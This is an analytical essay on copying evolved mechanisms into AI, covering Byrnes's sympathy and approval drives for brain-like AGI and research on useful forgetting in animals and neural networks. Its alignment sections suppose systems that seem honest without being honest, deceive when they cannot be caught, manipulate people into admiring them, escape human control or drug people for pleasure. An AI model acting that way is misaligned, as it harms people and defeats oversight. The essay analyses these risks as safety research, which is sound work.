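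One popular idea is to raise an AI system as loving parents raise a child. In 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this idea to a science-fiction episode that someone had described to him. The heroes capture an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that controls this ability and takes it back to his own ship, which can then fly through asteroids too.

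Yudkowsky called it the detached lever fallacy to expect a mechanism to work without the machinery it depends on. A lever does nothing once it is detached from the machinery it controls. Similarly, kind parenting works on children only because they have inherited brains that respond to it. People overlook this inheritance because nearly every child has it. Kind parenting is less common, so it seems to explain all of the difference in how children turn out.

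Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather. This takes more genetic machinery than always having a thick coat, because the animal also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to its hair. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to program an AI system to be kind in all circumstances than to become kind if its upbringing is kind. If he is right, anyone who can't program the first kind of system can't program the second either.

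Children add a lot to what they receive. For example, those who grow up hearing an improvised mixture of languages without full grammar go on to speak a new language with a full grammar. Wolves and chimpanzees lack the human machinery, and some that were raised from birth as members of a human family later seriously injured the people who raised them.

A reader replied that a conditional response isn't always more complicated than an unconditional one. A program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13. A general learner might likewise pick up kindness from its surroundings without a special mechanism for it. Today's language models are a partial example, since they learned from human text how people usually respond to kindness.

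In a later discussion of AI with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky repeated the fur-coat argument and said nobody should expect systems built by present methods to respond to an upbringing as a human child does. That seems right as a warning against treating children as evidence of how such systems will respond. A model that can imitate a grateful child may have no drive that would survive further training, and we can only find out by testing the model.

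### How genes could specify a wish to be liked

Researchers would have to find the machinery that responds to kindness before they could build it. Sutskever told Patel that he found it mysterious how evolution gave people social desires at all. A taste for good-smelling food is easy to explain, because smell begins with a chemical and genes can connect the cells that detect it to the brain's dopamine neurons. But no sense organ detects social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information, such as who laughed at a joke and who stopped replying to messages. Yet people reliably care about it, including many with serious mental or emotional problems.

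Sutskever had considered and rejected the possibility that genes attach reward to activity at a fixed location where the brain usually works out social standing. The idea was plausible because neurons mostly connect to their neighbours, so the cells that handle a function such as speech sit together, in roughly the same place in most people. But surgeons have removed half the brain from some children, and all their brain regions then developed in the remaining half. If the wish for approval depended on a fixed location, some of these children should have lost it.

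Alex Turner, who with Pope had urged alignment researchers to study how people acquire values, thinks genes mostly can't specify such desires directly. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he compared the genome to engineers who want an AI system to value trees. The system will learn a concept of a tree, but nobody knows in advance which parts of the network will hold it or in what form. So before training, the engineers can't write code that reads the system's estimate of how many trees there are. For the same reason, genes, which exist before the brain has learned anything, can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death, cheating or status. They can specify one that responds to a simple face-like pattern, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places.

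One suggestion is that the concept of a person may form at a predictable distance from the brain areas that detect edges and shapes. Turner replied that people born blind have a very different brain layout but still care about others. He first put the chance that genes have some way around the problem at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after talking with another researcher and later lowered it to 3.

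Several readers thought this was far too low. One pointed out that animals had complicated systems for handling hunger, danger and reproduction long before they had a cortex. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from these older systems, which people feel as bodily sensations. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the old fear response, which links the learned concept to that response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that such links give genes access to abstract concepts.

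Another reader suggested that genes supply a rough stand-in for a concept, which is enough to start learning. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing nearby, which is nearly always a parent. Once it has learned what the parent looks like, it no longer relies on the stand-in. But if a human or a glider is there instead, the chick follows that. Turner answered that imprinting starts from something the eyes can detect, so it doesn't show that genes can find a hidden concept. Someone else proposed that genes could in effect store ten compressed pictures of a tree and, once the brain had developed, attach reward to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly.

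Both sides of this dispute accept that genes can build simple detectors and that learning does a great deal afterwards, so they disagree largely about what counts as direct access. The chick's mistake matters more to anyone copying the mechanism, because it shows that a detector that works in a normal nest can attach the chick to the wrong thing elsewhere. A data centre is very different from a nest, so a copied detector could fail there in a similar way.

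Gene counts also suggest that the inborn machinery is simple. Humans have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons, or 4 billion connections per gene, so genes can't list every connection. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner and Pope's views, guessed that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If so, copying the innate part is a much smaller job than copying a set of human values, but the copy will produce those values only if the system's learning and experience supply the rest.

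### Byrnes's theory of sympathy and approval

Byrnes proposed a detailed answer to the puzzle in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a learning system and an innate steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, builds all of a person's concepts from experience. Genes specify the circuits of the steering system, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering system has no concept of a friend or an insult, so Byrnes had to explain how such a concept can trigger an innate reaction.

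Fear of spiders is a simple case. The brainstem has a crude detector for small, skittering shapes, which also reacts to centipedes and misses spiders that keep still. When the detector fires, the person becomes alert and looks at the spider. A predictor in the learning system uses the person's current thoughts to predict whether this reaction is coming, and corrects itself when it is wrong. In time, it can set off the reaction when someone merely says there is a spider nearby. Looking at the spider helps the predictor link the reaction to spiders. Otherwise, someone who was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared might learn to fear the singer.

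The brainstem also has detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. Suppose Ana notices Ben. Byrnes proposes that for a fraction of a second Ana's brain stops attending to her own bodily feelings. She has a predictor that learned from her own experience to recognise pleasure and distress. It keeps running while she thinks about Ben, so its output reflects how Ben seems to feel. The steering system can react to this output without understanding who Ben is.

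Whether Ben's pleasure feels good to Ana depends on whether she sees him as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake with him. In simplified form, Ana's reward is

*r* = *a* × *f* × *p*,

where *p* is how pleased Ben seems, *f* is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and *a* is how strongly Ben's presence rouses her. If *a* is 0.5 and Ben is in distress, with *p* = −4, Ana's reward is −2 if he is a friend and +2 if he is an enemy.

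Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces the wish to be liked. It responds most strongly when Ben grabs Ana's attention, often by looking at her or saying hello. At such moments Ben is thinking about Ana, so if he seems pleased, he is probably pleased with her. After many of these moments, Ana wants Ben to think well of her. If this is right, genes only need to supply detectors for things like eye contact and voices, not a sensor for social standing. It would also explain why blind people care about approval, since they can learn to want it from hearing voices.

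Depending on how Ana sees Ben and what he is thinking about, the circuit gives four kinds of reward:

| | Ben is thinking about something else | Ben is thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sees Ben as a friend | Sympathy Reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants him to like and admire her |
| Ana sees Ben as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight with him |

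Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified. He doesn't know where the neurons that mark friends and enemies are, though he suspects the hypothalamus. Experiments on rats fit the theory but do little to confirm it. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes points out that they needn't be reading the other rat's feelings to do this, because they may just find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding.

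A single setting for friend or enemy is also too simple to explain some human behaviour. One commenter on *Social drives 1* (2025), a follow-up by Byrnes, noted that people can feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier while still opposing that soldier's side. The commenter also cited a finding that people feel more threatened when someone close to them outperforms them at something they care about than when a stranger does. The setting might change from moment to moment, but a theory that allows this freely would be hard to disprove.

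Under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's companion post on approval, another commenter argued that the wish for approval can keep people enforcing a norm but can't explain why they began. People punish harmless offences such as bad fashion, where sympathy for a victim can't be the motive. Byrnes agreed that this was a good objection and suggested that such patterns begin for non-social reasons and that the wish for approval later sustains them. Designers who copied only the circuit might therefore get a system that enforces whatever norms it finds.

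### Building the drives into an AI system

Byrnes is interested in "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns the way the human cortex does. He distinguishes two ways to make it safe. With "controlled" AGI, designers choose a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to make the system pursue it. With "social-instinct" AGI, they give the system an edited set of human social drives and let it form its own goals. Their confidence in the system then depends on knowing how such drives produce goals.

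He recommends working on both, because designers could combine them and nobody knows whether either is feasible. Nature has no example of a controlled AGI, but people with social drives are at least sometimes good to one another.

But this example would be a simple argument for safety only if the AI system resembled people in every respect. A social-instinct AGI wouldn't have a human body or childhood, it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones, and its designers would probably have copied the drives imperfectly. Byrnes accepts that the designers would therefore need a much harder argument. They would have to explain exactly how social drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, and predict what that combination would produce in the machine. That argument is the fourth premise in full, and nobody can yet supply the explanation it requires.

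In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes three ingredients:

- The system needs concepts of human emotions that the designers' code can recognise. It could have similar emotions of its own and learn to recognise them in others. Alternatively, it could form the concepts by watching videos of people, and researchers could then find and label them inside the network. Byrnes leans towards this second method.
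- It has to use these concepts when it notices people. Designers could build detectors for faces and voices and reward the system for paying attention to them.
- Its thoughts about people's feelings have to produce reward. Videos could be enough for sympathy, but approval requires live people who react to the system itself, because people in a video aren't thinking about it.

Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two hostile kinds by making the system treat everyone as a friend. He doesn't think it would need spite to stand up to a bully, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough. But he isn't sure the hostile emotions can be removed. The circuit reads other people's feelings with predictors trained on the system's own feelings, so a system that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in other people. Designers might have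 to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way to teach the concept.

According to Byrnes, neither of the two friendly rewards, sympathy and the wish for approval, is enough by itself. Sympathy alone rewards the system for making people feel pleasure, whatever else they want. In *Social drives 1*, he notes that sympathy gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. The wish for approval usually restrains them, because it leads them to follow norms, respect others' choices and take pride in doing so.

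A system that seeks approval can get as much of it by looking honest as by being honest. Byrnes expects the system to learn to look honest first, since people react immediately to how it comes across. He therefore prefers to start from a desire that isn't social. A person who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and so comes to take pride in knowing about wine. Similarly, a system that hates being confused and loves to understand things might come to admire people who think clearly, and then take pride in being truthful. Byrnes believes this is how he became scrupulous about honesty.

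The result would be what Byrnes calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would study the dangers of more advanced AI and tell people what it found. One reader doubted that honesty and curiosity would be enough to guide such a system, because it could investigate countless things, and people seem to choose among them partly by an unconscious sense of what will raise their status. Byrnes answered that the system should also have long-term goals, as he himself does. This makes the plan more realistic but also more complicated, because a system that cares too much about the future may decide to escape human control.

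### Pleasure, honesty and the moral circle

Byrnes devotes much of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* to ways his own plan could fail. He assumes that someone has built brain-like AGI, that it pursues reward ruthlessly, and that other groups will build their own within a year or two. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction. He hates the plan and expects it to fail, but considers the alternatives worse.

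The system might care about the wrong things. The human detectors for faces, voices and movement work well for family members, but people disagree about whether to care about flies, and children worry about teddy bears. An AI system might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or might spend resources on the welfare of toys. Sympathy can even make such mistakes attractive, because another person's suffering is unpleasant and people are tempted to look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or tell themselves that the sufferer is fine. A machine with the same drive would have the same temptation. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people alone and rely on people to ask that animals be treated well, which many of them want when it requires no sacrifice.

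Honesty may also depend on a balance of power. Byrnes argues both sides of this, as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people are honest largely because they can imagine getting caught, and that a sufficiently powerful system would know when it couldn't be caught. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist replies that people also act from pride. Some try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or of a cartoon character who can't catch or reward them.

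The pessimist then says that pride needs occasional reminders from people who can object, because those with unchecked power tend to start behaving badly. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who stayed fairly sane and humble despite having great power in Singapore for 30 years, and hopes that designers can find whatever makes the reminders necessary and adjust it. This may be fundamentally difficult. A system that keeps learning from people's reactions may find unintended ways to get good ones, but if it stops, its old lessons may lose their meaning as the world and its own ideas change.

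The optimist also examines Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about telling a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered by an honest disagreement that makes someone think less of him. If fear of disapproval kept him honest, the disagreement would bother him more than the lie. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power but won't do so automatically. His example shows that honesty isn't always a calculation about getting caught, but it relies on the introspection of one person who has never had the power to deceive everyone safely.

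The remaining worry is that sympathy may eventually override the system's other values. A system that cares only about pleasure might strap people to tables and give them heroin. One that also respects social norms might reach the same outcome slowly, by shifting the norms a little at a time. Optimists expect the norm-respecting part of the system to detect the gradual shift and resist it. Pessimists answer that human culture has drifted a long way without anyone planning it. Optimists reply that nobody is in charge of culture, whereas a single very capable system could plan ahead and protect what it values.

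According to the optimist, very strong sympathy would make the system ruthless and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful and safe. The pessimist half accepts this, but it doesn't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system multiplies the pleasure it causes by a weight *w* and subtracts the costs. Ordinary help produces 10 units of pleasure and takes effort worth 0.1, so the system helps only if *w* is above 0.01. Drugging everyone produces 1,000 units but violates norms, at a cost of 50. The system prefers this to ordinary help if

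1,000*w* − 50 > 10*w* − 0.1,

which is true when *w* is above about 0.05. Any weight between 0.01 and 0.05 is therefore useful and safe. But if the system becomes able to produce a million units of pleasure, it will prefer drugging everyone at any weight above about 0.00005. No useful weight is then safe.

A safe range could return if the penalty for violating norms grew with the system's power, or if the system refused to violate them whatever the benefit. People seem to have something like this, since most would not force a stranger into a machine that gave perfect happiness. But no person has ever been able to offer everyone such a machine, so human behaviour doesn't show how the balance would hold in a system that could, and neither would tests at one level of ability.

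Byrnes admits that nobody who understood algorithms but had never met a human would propose the plan. It tries to make a machine honest by combining a circuit for reading feelings, a dislike of confusion and a poorly understood interaction between the two. The pessimist he imagines finds it terrifying to rely on something so convoluted in a world of new technologies and unprecedented power. The optimist he imagines is encouraged, because the human example has revealed an idea that people would otherwise have missed and there may be better ones like it. The optimist adds that it would be "quite surprising" if the best alignment plan were the one that copies biology.

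That remark limits the argument from evolution. Human social drives are a source of ideas about how a reward function could produce honesty or concern for others. Once researchers understand why a drive works, they can look for a simpler design with the same effect, perhaps using tools that parents don't have. For instance, Byrnes asks whether programmers could look inside an AI system and tie its pride directly to honesty.

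### Copying the drives or recreating the pressure

In a related proposal from 2017, David Jilk and colleagues suggested identifying the basic human drives, building them into an AI system and then raising it in a loving family. This avoids the detached lever fallacy, because the system would have machinery that responds to the parents' kindness. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work but doubts it is necessary. He also warns that a system that never stops learning will eventually adopt whatever behaviour its drives favour in the real world, as grown children do when they move to a distant city. Under Cameron Berg's "prosocial brain algorithms" proposal, researchers would likewise start from the brain, looking for the computations behind people's concern for others so that engineers can implement them.

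Softmax, a company co-founded by Emmett Shear, trains many AI agents together in simulated worlds, hoping they will learn to cooperate and align with one another. It wants to recreate some of the selection pressure, while Byrnes, Jilk and Berg want to copy what that pressure produced.

Researchers can recreate the pressure without knowing how the brain's mechanism works. If Byrnes is wrong about the hypothalamus, a copy of his circuit may fail, but agents in a simulated world could still learn to cooperate by other means. However, the designers don't choose what the agents learn. Byrnes can at least try to leave spite out, whereas a simulation that rewards cooperation may also reward revenge, favouritism and hostility to outsiders, which can all help a group of cooperators hold together. Researchers would then have to find out what the agents had learned, which is the problem of hidden concepts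 that Turner described.

The simulated pressure also has to resemble the situation in which people will rely on the agents. Suppose an agent loses 2 points by helping, and a partner of equal ability can later return help worth 5. The agent gains on average if the chance of getting help back is above 40 per cent. If the partner is much weaker and can return help worth only 1 point, the agent loses by helping even if the partner is certain to return it. Agents trained only among equals might still help the weak out of habit, but further training could remove the habit once they could tell weak partners from equal ones.

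The most informative experiment would pair the trained agents with partners who can neither return their help nor punish them, and who look unlike anyone they met in training. The agents would then train for a long time in a setting where exploiting these partners earns more reward than helping them. If they kept helping, that would be evidence of a stable concern for others. High cooperation scores in the original training environment would be much weaker evidence, since selfish agents could achieve them too.

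Designers could also combine the approaches by starting with Byrnes's rewards and finding the best strengths of sympathy and approval through the kind of search that Singh and colleagues ran on simulated animals. This would test the drives under conditions no human has faced. But a simulation can include only opportunities its designers have thought of, and a more capable system might find others.

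## Forgetting

Forgetting is much easier to study than human social drives. A researcher can add forgetting to a small model, train an otherwise identical model without it, and compare the two. Nobody can yet build human social drives into an advanced AI system and watch what happens over many years. Forgetting is therefore a good case for checking how much an evolutionary clue adds to the results of an experiment.

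Researchers use "forgetting" for three different things. Useful decay improves a learner's decisions by gradually discarding old or detailed information. Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of old skills when it trains on a new task. Unlearning is the deliberate removal of knowledge that developers don't want a model to have, such as someone's private data or instructions for making a weapon. The argument from evolution supports only useful decay, since animals mostly escape catastrophic forgetting and none removes a memory to prevent others from misusing it.

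### Why animals forget

*The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017) argues that memory exists to guide decisions, which doesn't always require an accurate record of the past. It cites Patient S., whom the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied. He remembered events in great detail and could forget something only by willing himself to, but he couldn't generalise from one event to another.

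Forgetting might help in two ways. It could remove information that has become misleading because the world has changed. It could also reduce overfitting, which means learning the accidental details of particular examples along with the pattern they share. A very detailed memory encourages overfitting when experience is noisy. Someone who remembers the markings on every football they have seen may be worse at predicting the next one than someone who remembers only that footballs usually have pentagons and hexagons.

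The evidence for the first benefit is good. Researchers gave fruit flies a shock with one odour and no shock with another. Flies normally forget such a lesson within hours, but when the researchers blocked a protein called Rac, the flies remembered it for more than a day. These flies then had trouble when the shock switched to the other odour. Flies with extra Rac activity forgot the first lesson sooner and learned the reversed one more easily.

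Research on mice gave a similar result. Researchers taught mice to pair certain odours with certain places, then increased the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, which rewired it and made the mice forget the pairs. When the researchers swapped the pairs, these mice learned the new arrangement faster than other mice. They had no advantage with odours and places that were new to them, so forgetting had helped only by removing memories of the old pairs that conflicted with the new ones.

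There is less evidence that forgetting prevents overfitting. Rats that receive a shock in one box at first fear only that box, but later fear a different box too. Blocking a chemical process that weakens connections between neurons stops this generalisation. But *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* (Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards, 2022) points out that blocking the process may affect the brain in other ways, so the experiment can't show that forgetting caused the rats to generalise.

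A simple calculation shows how quickly an animal should forget. Suppose a smell signals either food or danger, and switches from one to the other with probability *h* at each step. An animal that has just found food should believe, *t* steps later, that the smell still signals food with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2*h*)^*t*.

If *h* is 1 per cent, this is about 68 per cent after 50 steps. If *h* is 10 per cent, it is almost exactly 50 per cent, so the old observation is useless. If *h* is zero, the animal should never forget.

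*A Normative Theory of Forgetting* (Brea, Urbanczik and Senn, 2014) develops a fuller version with reward, punishment and a neutral state. It explains why fruit flies forget punishments about twice as fast as rewards. A fly has to approach a smell to learn what it now signals. If it stays away, it may miss food for a long time, so it does better to take the risk again fairly soon. The model also fits findings that flies forget faster after contradictory lessons, which suggest a fast-changing world, and more slowly after lessons spread over time. Biologists already knew these facts, so the model did not predict them, but the fit is still evidence that forgetting is an adaptation.

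Some wasps also form lasting memories more readily when what they learn is more reliable. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* (Leadbeater and Watrobska, 2025) describes a wasp that lays its eggs in the caterpillars of two kinds of butterfly. One butterfly scatters single eggs over various plants, and the wasp forms a lasting memory of a plant only after finding caterpillars there several times. The other lays its eggs in clusters, so the plant better predicts where the wasp will find more caterpillars, and the wasp forms a lasting memory after one find. A distantly related wasp that attacks the eggs of the same butterflies shows the same pattern.

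### The cost of remembering

The rival explanation is that animals forget because storing and retrieving memories takes a lot of resources. If that were the only reason, animal forgetting would be a poor model for a machine with plenty of storage.

Richards and Frankland reject the simplest explanation, that the brain needs to make room for new memories. They estimate that a tenth of the brain's 80 to 90 billion neurons could store about a billion memories, about one for every two seconds a person is awake in 80 years. The estimate is shaky because it comes from a standard model in which every neuron connects to every other. Real neurons connect to only a tiny fraction of the others, which would greatly lower the capacity, though storing each memory in only a few neurons would raise it again. The animals that remember more when researchers block forgetting are better evidence of spare capacity.

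Energy is a more serious constraint on memory. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* cites an experiment in which fruit flies that had learned a task died 20 per cent faster when starved than flies that had not learned it. In *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body*, Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017) found that flies double their sugar intake while they begin to form a long-term memory. Starved flies stop forming such memories and rely on a kind that takes less energy but fades within days.

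But these experiments are about the energy it takes to form a memory, and keeping one may take much less. Leadbeater and Watrobska note that leaf-cutting ants grow extra connections when they learn and later lose them, yet still remember the lesson. Saving energy could therefore explain why a fly doesn't form a lasting memory, but it is a weaker explanation of why a fly would actively destroy one. It also doesn't explain why contradictory lessons speed up forgetting. The two explanations are probably true of different memories.

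A larger store may also take longer to search. The difference is small for a computer with a sorted index, which needs about 20 comparisons to find one record among a million and about 30 among a billion. It is larger for a language model's working text, because a standard transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

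A computer can also avoid much of the need to forget. It can date each memory and use a formula like the one above to decide how much to trust it. It can then be as flexible as the forgetful fly while keeping its old memories. Some animal forgetting may work similarly. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* presents evidence that a forgotten memory can remain in the brain and become active again, and models forgetting as a kind of learning about which memories are still relevant.

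### Forgetting in simple learners

Engineers have used a form of forgetting for decades. Weight decay shrinks every connection *w* in a network slightly at each training step:

*w* ← (1 − *k*)*w* − η × (slope of the error).

Here *k* is the rate of decay and η is the size of the learning step. A connection fades unless the examples keep reinforcing it. If *k* is 0.001, its strength halves about every 690 steps. This makes the network simpler, and it usually overfits less. Richards and Frankland compare weight decay to the weakening of connections in the brain. They also compare two related methods to changes in the brain: deleting connections to the loss of connections, and adding noise to them to the growth of new neurons. The likeness is suggestive, but the case for weight decay comes from statistics and trials, so it doesn't depend on whether animals forget.

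Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards tested forgetting more directly. Their simulated agent searched a grid of 400 squares for a reward, starting from a random square each time. It remembered what had followed each move from each square. When it had no memory of its current square, it used its memory of the square with the most similar description. The researchers limited the number of squares it could remember and ran 5,000 searches in each of four layouts.

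Forgetting helped only when the descriptions reflected which squares were near each other and the agents discarded the memories they had gone longest without updating. Under those conditions, agents generally did best with room for 60 to 70 per cent of the squares. Their memories of neighbouring squares then led to similar moves, and they took slightly shorter paths. When the descriptions were arbitrary, any limit on memory made the agents perform worse, because the closest match could come from anywhere on the grid. Discarding memories at random also removed the benefit, because it was as likely to erase memories of doorways and squares near the reward as memories of remote corners.

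The improvement was modest and may partly reflect a weakness of the agent. For each move, the agent kept only the latest result, so one aimless walk could overwrite a good memory. An agent that averaged many results might have performed as well without forgetting anything.

### Memory limits and learning language

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that people's poor memory is "a feature, not a bug", because it forces them to look for general patterns. A language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, and Karpathy suspects that remembering so much text distracts it. When he wrote a program in an unusual style, the coding models of the time kept trying to insert the standard components they had seen all over the internet. He would like a model that keeps its methods of thinking but remembers far fewer facts, and looks facts up when it needs them.

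Patel pointed out that young children, who are excellent at learning languages, later remember nothing of those years. But children differ from language models in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that poor memory makes children good learners. Researchers have been testing the idea on neural networks since the 1990s.

*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) trained small networks to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences had clauses inside them, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls", where the network has to connect "see" with "boys" across the words in between. Networks with full memory from the start failed to learn the task. Elman then trained networks whose memory he wiped every few words at first and less often as training went on. These networks succeeded, apparently because they learned simple patterns before they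 had to deal with long ones. Elman called this "starting small" and suggested that a child's limited memory might help in the same way.

In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) could not find the benefit of starting small. Their simulated networks learned similar languages without it. Starting with simple material even made learning harder when the language had realistic restrictions on which words go together, since those restrictions help a network connect distant words. Rohde and Plaut had already disputed Elman's result in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997). The result's apparent support for a theory about children turned out to depend on the details of the simulation.

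Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, returned to the question with transformers, which normally have perfect access to every token in their window. They trained small models of 13.7 million parameters on 10 million words, about as much as a child hears in the first two to five years. To imitate forgetting, they multiplied the attention a model paid to a token *d* places back by

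*B*(*d*) = 1 − [(*d* − *E* + 1) / (*n* − *E*)]^(1/(*e*α)).

In this formula *n* is the length of the window, α sets how steep the decay is, *e* is about 2.718, and *E* is the length of a buffer of recent tokens that the decay does not affect. With α = 2, a buffer of 10 and, for illustration, a window of 256, the model keeps about 64 per cent of its attention to a token 10 places back, 28 per cent at 50 places and none at 255.

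The first version made the models worse. They misspelt words, which suggests the decay was breaking links between pieces of the same word. People retain the last few words almost perfectly for a moment, so Thamma and Heilbron added a buffer of 5 or 10 tokens. They trained ten models of each kind and compared each with a perfect-memory model that had the same random starting point and saw the same data in the same order.

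With a buffer of 10, the average prediction error fell by 0.0135, so the models typically gave the correct next token about 1.4 per cent more probability. When the models learned from 100 million words, the error fell by 0.0207, or about 2.1 per cent more probability. The forgetful models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, by 1.0 percentage point after the smaller training set and 2.3 after the larger. The gains in prediction are about the same size as the differences between random starting points, so they could be detected only because the models were carefully paired.

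The simplest explanation is that nearby words matter most in language, and decay builds this into the model before training. Forgetting exact words might also push a model towards more abstract patterns, as Karpathy suggests for people, but the experiments can't separate the two explanations. If the first is right, the benefit should shrink as models get enough data to learn this pattern without decay. Thamma and Heilbron expect this at the billions or trillions of tokens that developers now use. The results don't show it yet, since the gain was larger with 100 million words than with 10 million.

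They also tested whether the forgetful models had become more like people. Readers slow down at unexpected words, so a model's estimates of how unexpected words are can predict how long people take to read them. The forgetful models predicted reading times less accurately, both when readers pressed a button to see each word and when researchers tracked their eyes. Thamma and Heilbron report that other ways of favouring recent words have improved such predictions, so the form of the decay seems to matter. A designer can't assume that copying one human limit will make a system more human in other respects.

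They also describe 2025 work by Masato Mita and colleagues that revived Elman's approach, starting with severe limits on a model's memory and relaxing them until the memory was perfect. The model's grasp of grammar improved, but mostly late in training, after the researchers had loosened the limits considerably. This does not fit well with the idea that the early limits cause the improvement.

Other engineers have gone further from the human pattern. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) repeatedly resets the part of a language model that stores the meanings of individual tokens, so the rest of the model, which keeps learning, can't rely on any particular vocabulary. Models trained this way adapted to new languages faster and from less data, especially to languages unlike English. The method worked even though no animal is known to erase its vocabulary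 at regular intervals. Zhixuan Lin and colleagues' Forgetting Transformer (2025) learns from the text itself how quickly attention to earlier tokens should fade, so its designers didn't have to estimate the human rate of forgetting. It modelled long texts better than a standard transformer.

### Catastrophic forgetting and sleep

A network with two connections can show how catastrophic forgetting happens. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In the old task, the input (1, 1) should give 1, and the network has learned to do this with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5. In a new task, the input (1, 0) should give 0. Training on the new task alone lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, so the old task now gives 0.5 instead of 1. Yet the network could do both tasks with *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, and training on a mix of old and new examples finds these weights.

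According to complementary learning systems theory, from the 1990s, brains do something similar. The hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly, and replay, often during sleep, lets the neocortex mix new lessons with old ones. Richards and Frankland add that memories of events, which depend on the hippocampus, tend to fade faster than general knowledge does. A brain can therefore benefit from decay in one memory store while protecting another from catastrophic forgetting.

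The presence of sleep in so many animals is weaker evidence for giving machines a sleep phase than it seems. Jellyfish sleep but have neither a hippocampus nor a neocortex, so their sleep can't be evidence for moving memories from one to the other. If all these animals inherited sleep from a common ancestor, they count as only one case. A sleeping animal can't feed or watch for predators, so the long survival of sleep suggests that it does something important, but doesn't show what that is.

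Biologists have proposed several possible functions of sleep. According to *Unraveling the complexities of circadian and sleep interactions with memory formation*, one hypothesis is that the brain weakens its connections during sleep to save energy. In fruit flies, sleep also protects memories by quieting the dopamine neurons that cause forgetting. These functions would lead to different machine designs.

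The tests on machines are more informative. In 2022, Timothy Tadros and colleagues trained networks on several image-recognition tasks, one after another, and then put them through a sleep-like phase. In this phase, they fed the networks noise, and a simple rule changed each connection according to whether the units at its two ends were active together. The networks recovered part of the skills they seemed to have lost, without seeing the old images again, so the new training had evidently hidden some of the old skills without erasing them. This sleep-like phase is closer to biological sleep than the method of Behrouz and colleagues, whose model writes its own practice material.

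Karpathy told Patel that practice material of that kind carries a risk, because a model's outputs look reasonable one by one but cover a very narrow range. He said ChatGPT had only about three jokes. A model that trains on too much of its own writing therefore gets worse. Patel mentioned a theory that dreams are strange because strange experiences keep the brain from overfitting to daily life. Karpathy found it interesting and thought the brain might have some way of adding variety. A designer would still have to find out what kind of variety helps a model.

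Machines also have alternatives that brains lack. A developer can keep the old training data and mix it with the new, as long as storage and privacy rules allow. A model also doesn't have to stop working to train, as an animal does to sleep, because one copy can serve users while another trains. An animal has only one brain, which may be the main reason it has to act and sleep at different times.

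### What the four premises support

The first premise is unusually well supported for useful decay. Flies, worms, rats and mice have molecular machinery that removes memories. Researchers can turn some of this machinery up or down, and its effects match what an animal would need in a changing world. The premise is less secure for sleep, because nobody knows which of sleep's functions selection favoured first or most.

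The second premise is plausible for a robot that learns from little data in a changing environment and has no room for dated records, but much less so for a language model with trillions of tokens to learn from and a searchable archive. *Exploring the associative learning capabilities of the segmented attractor network*, which tested decay in an artificial memory, recommends a higher rate of forgetting for changing environments and little or none for fixed ones.

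Designers want good decisions, as the third premise requires, but they often also want exact records, which a fly doesn't need. An AI medical assistant that discards its least-used notes could lose the only mention of an allergy, and an agent that deletes its history is harder to audit after something goes wrong. In brains, some emotional memories seem to resist forgetting, which partly addresses this problem. A designer can address it more directly by marking the notes that must be kept.

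As for the fourth premise, the mechanism can be copied in a few lines of code, but it worked only with the right additions. Decay harmed the transformers until they had a buffer, and it harmed the searching agents when it removed memories at random. *A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain* argues that forgetting helps animals only if something signals that a memory has become irrelevant.

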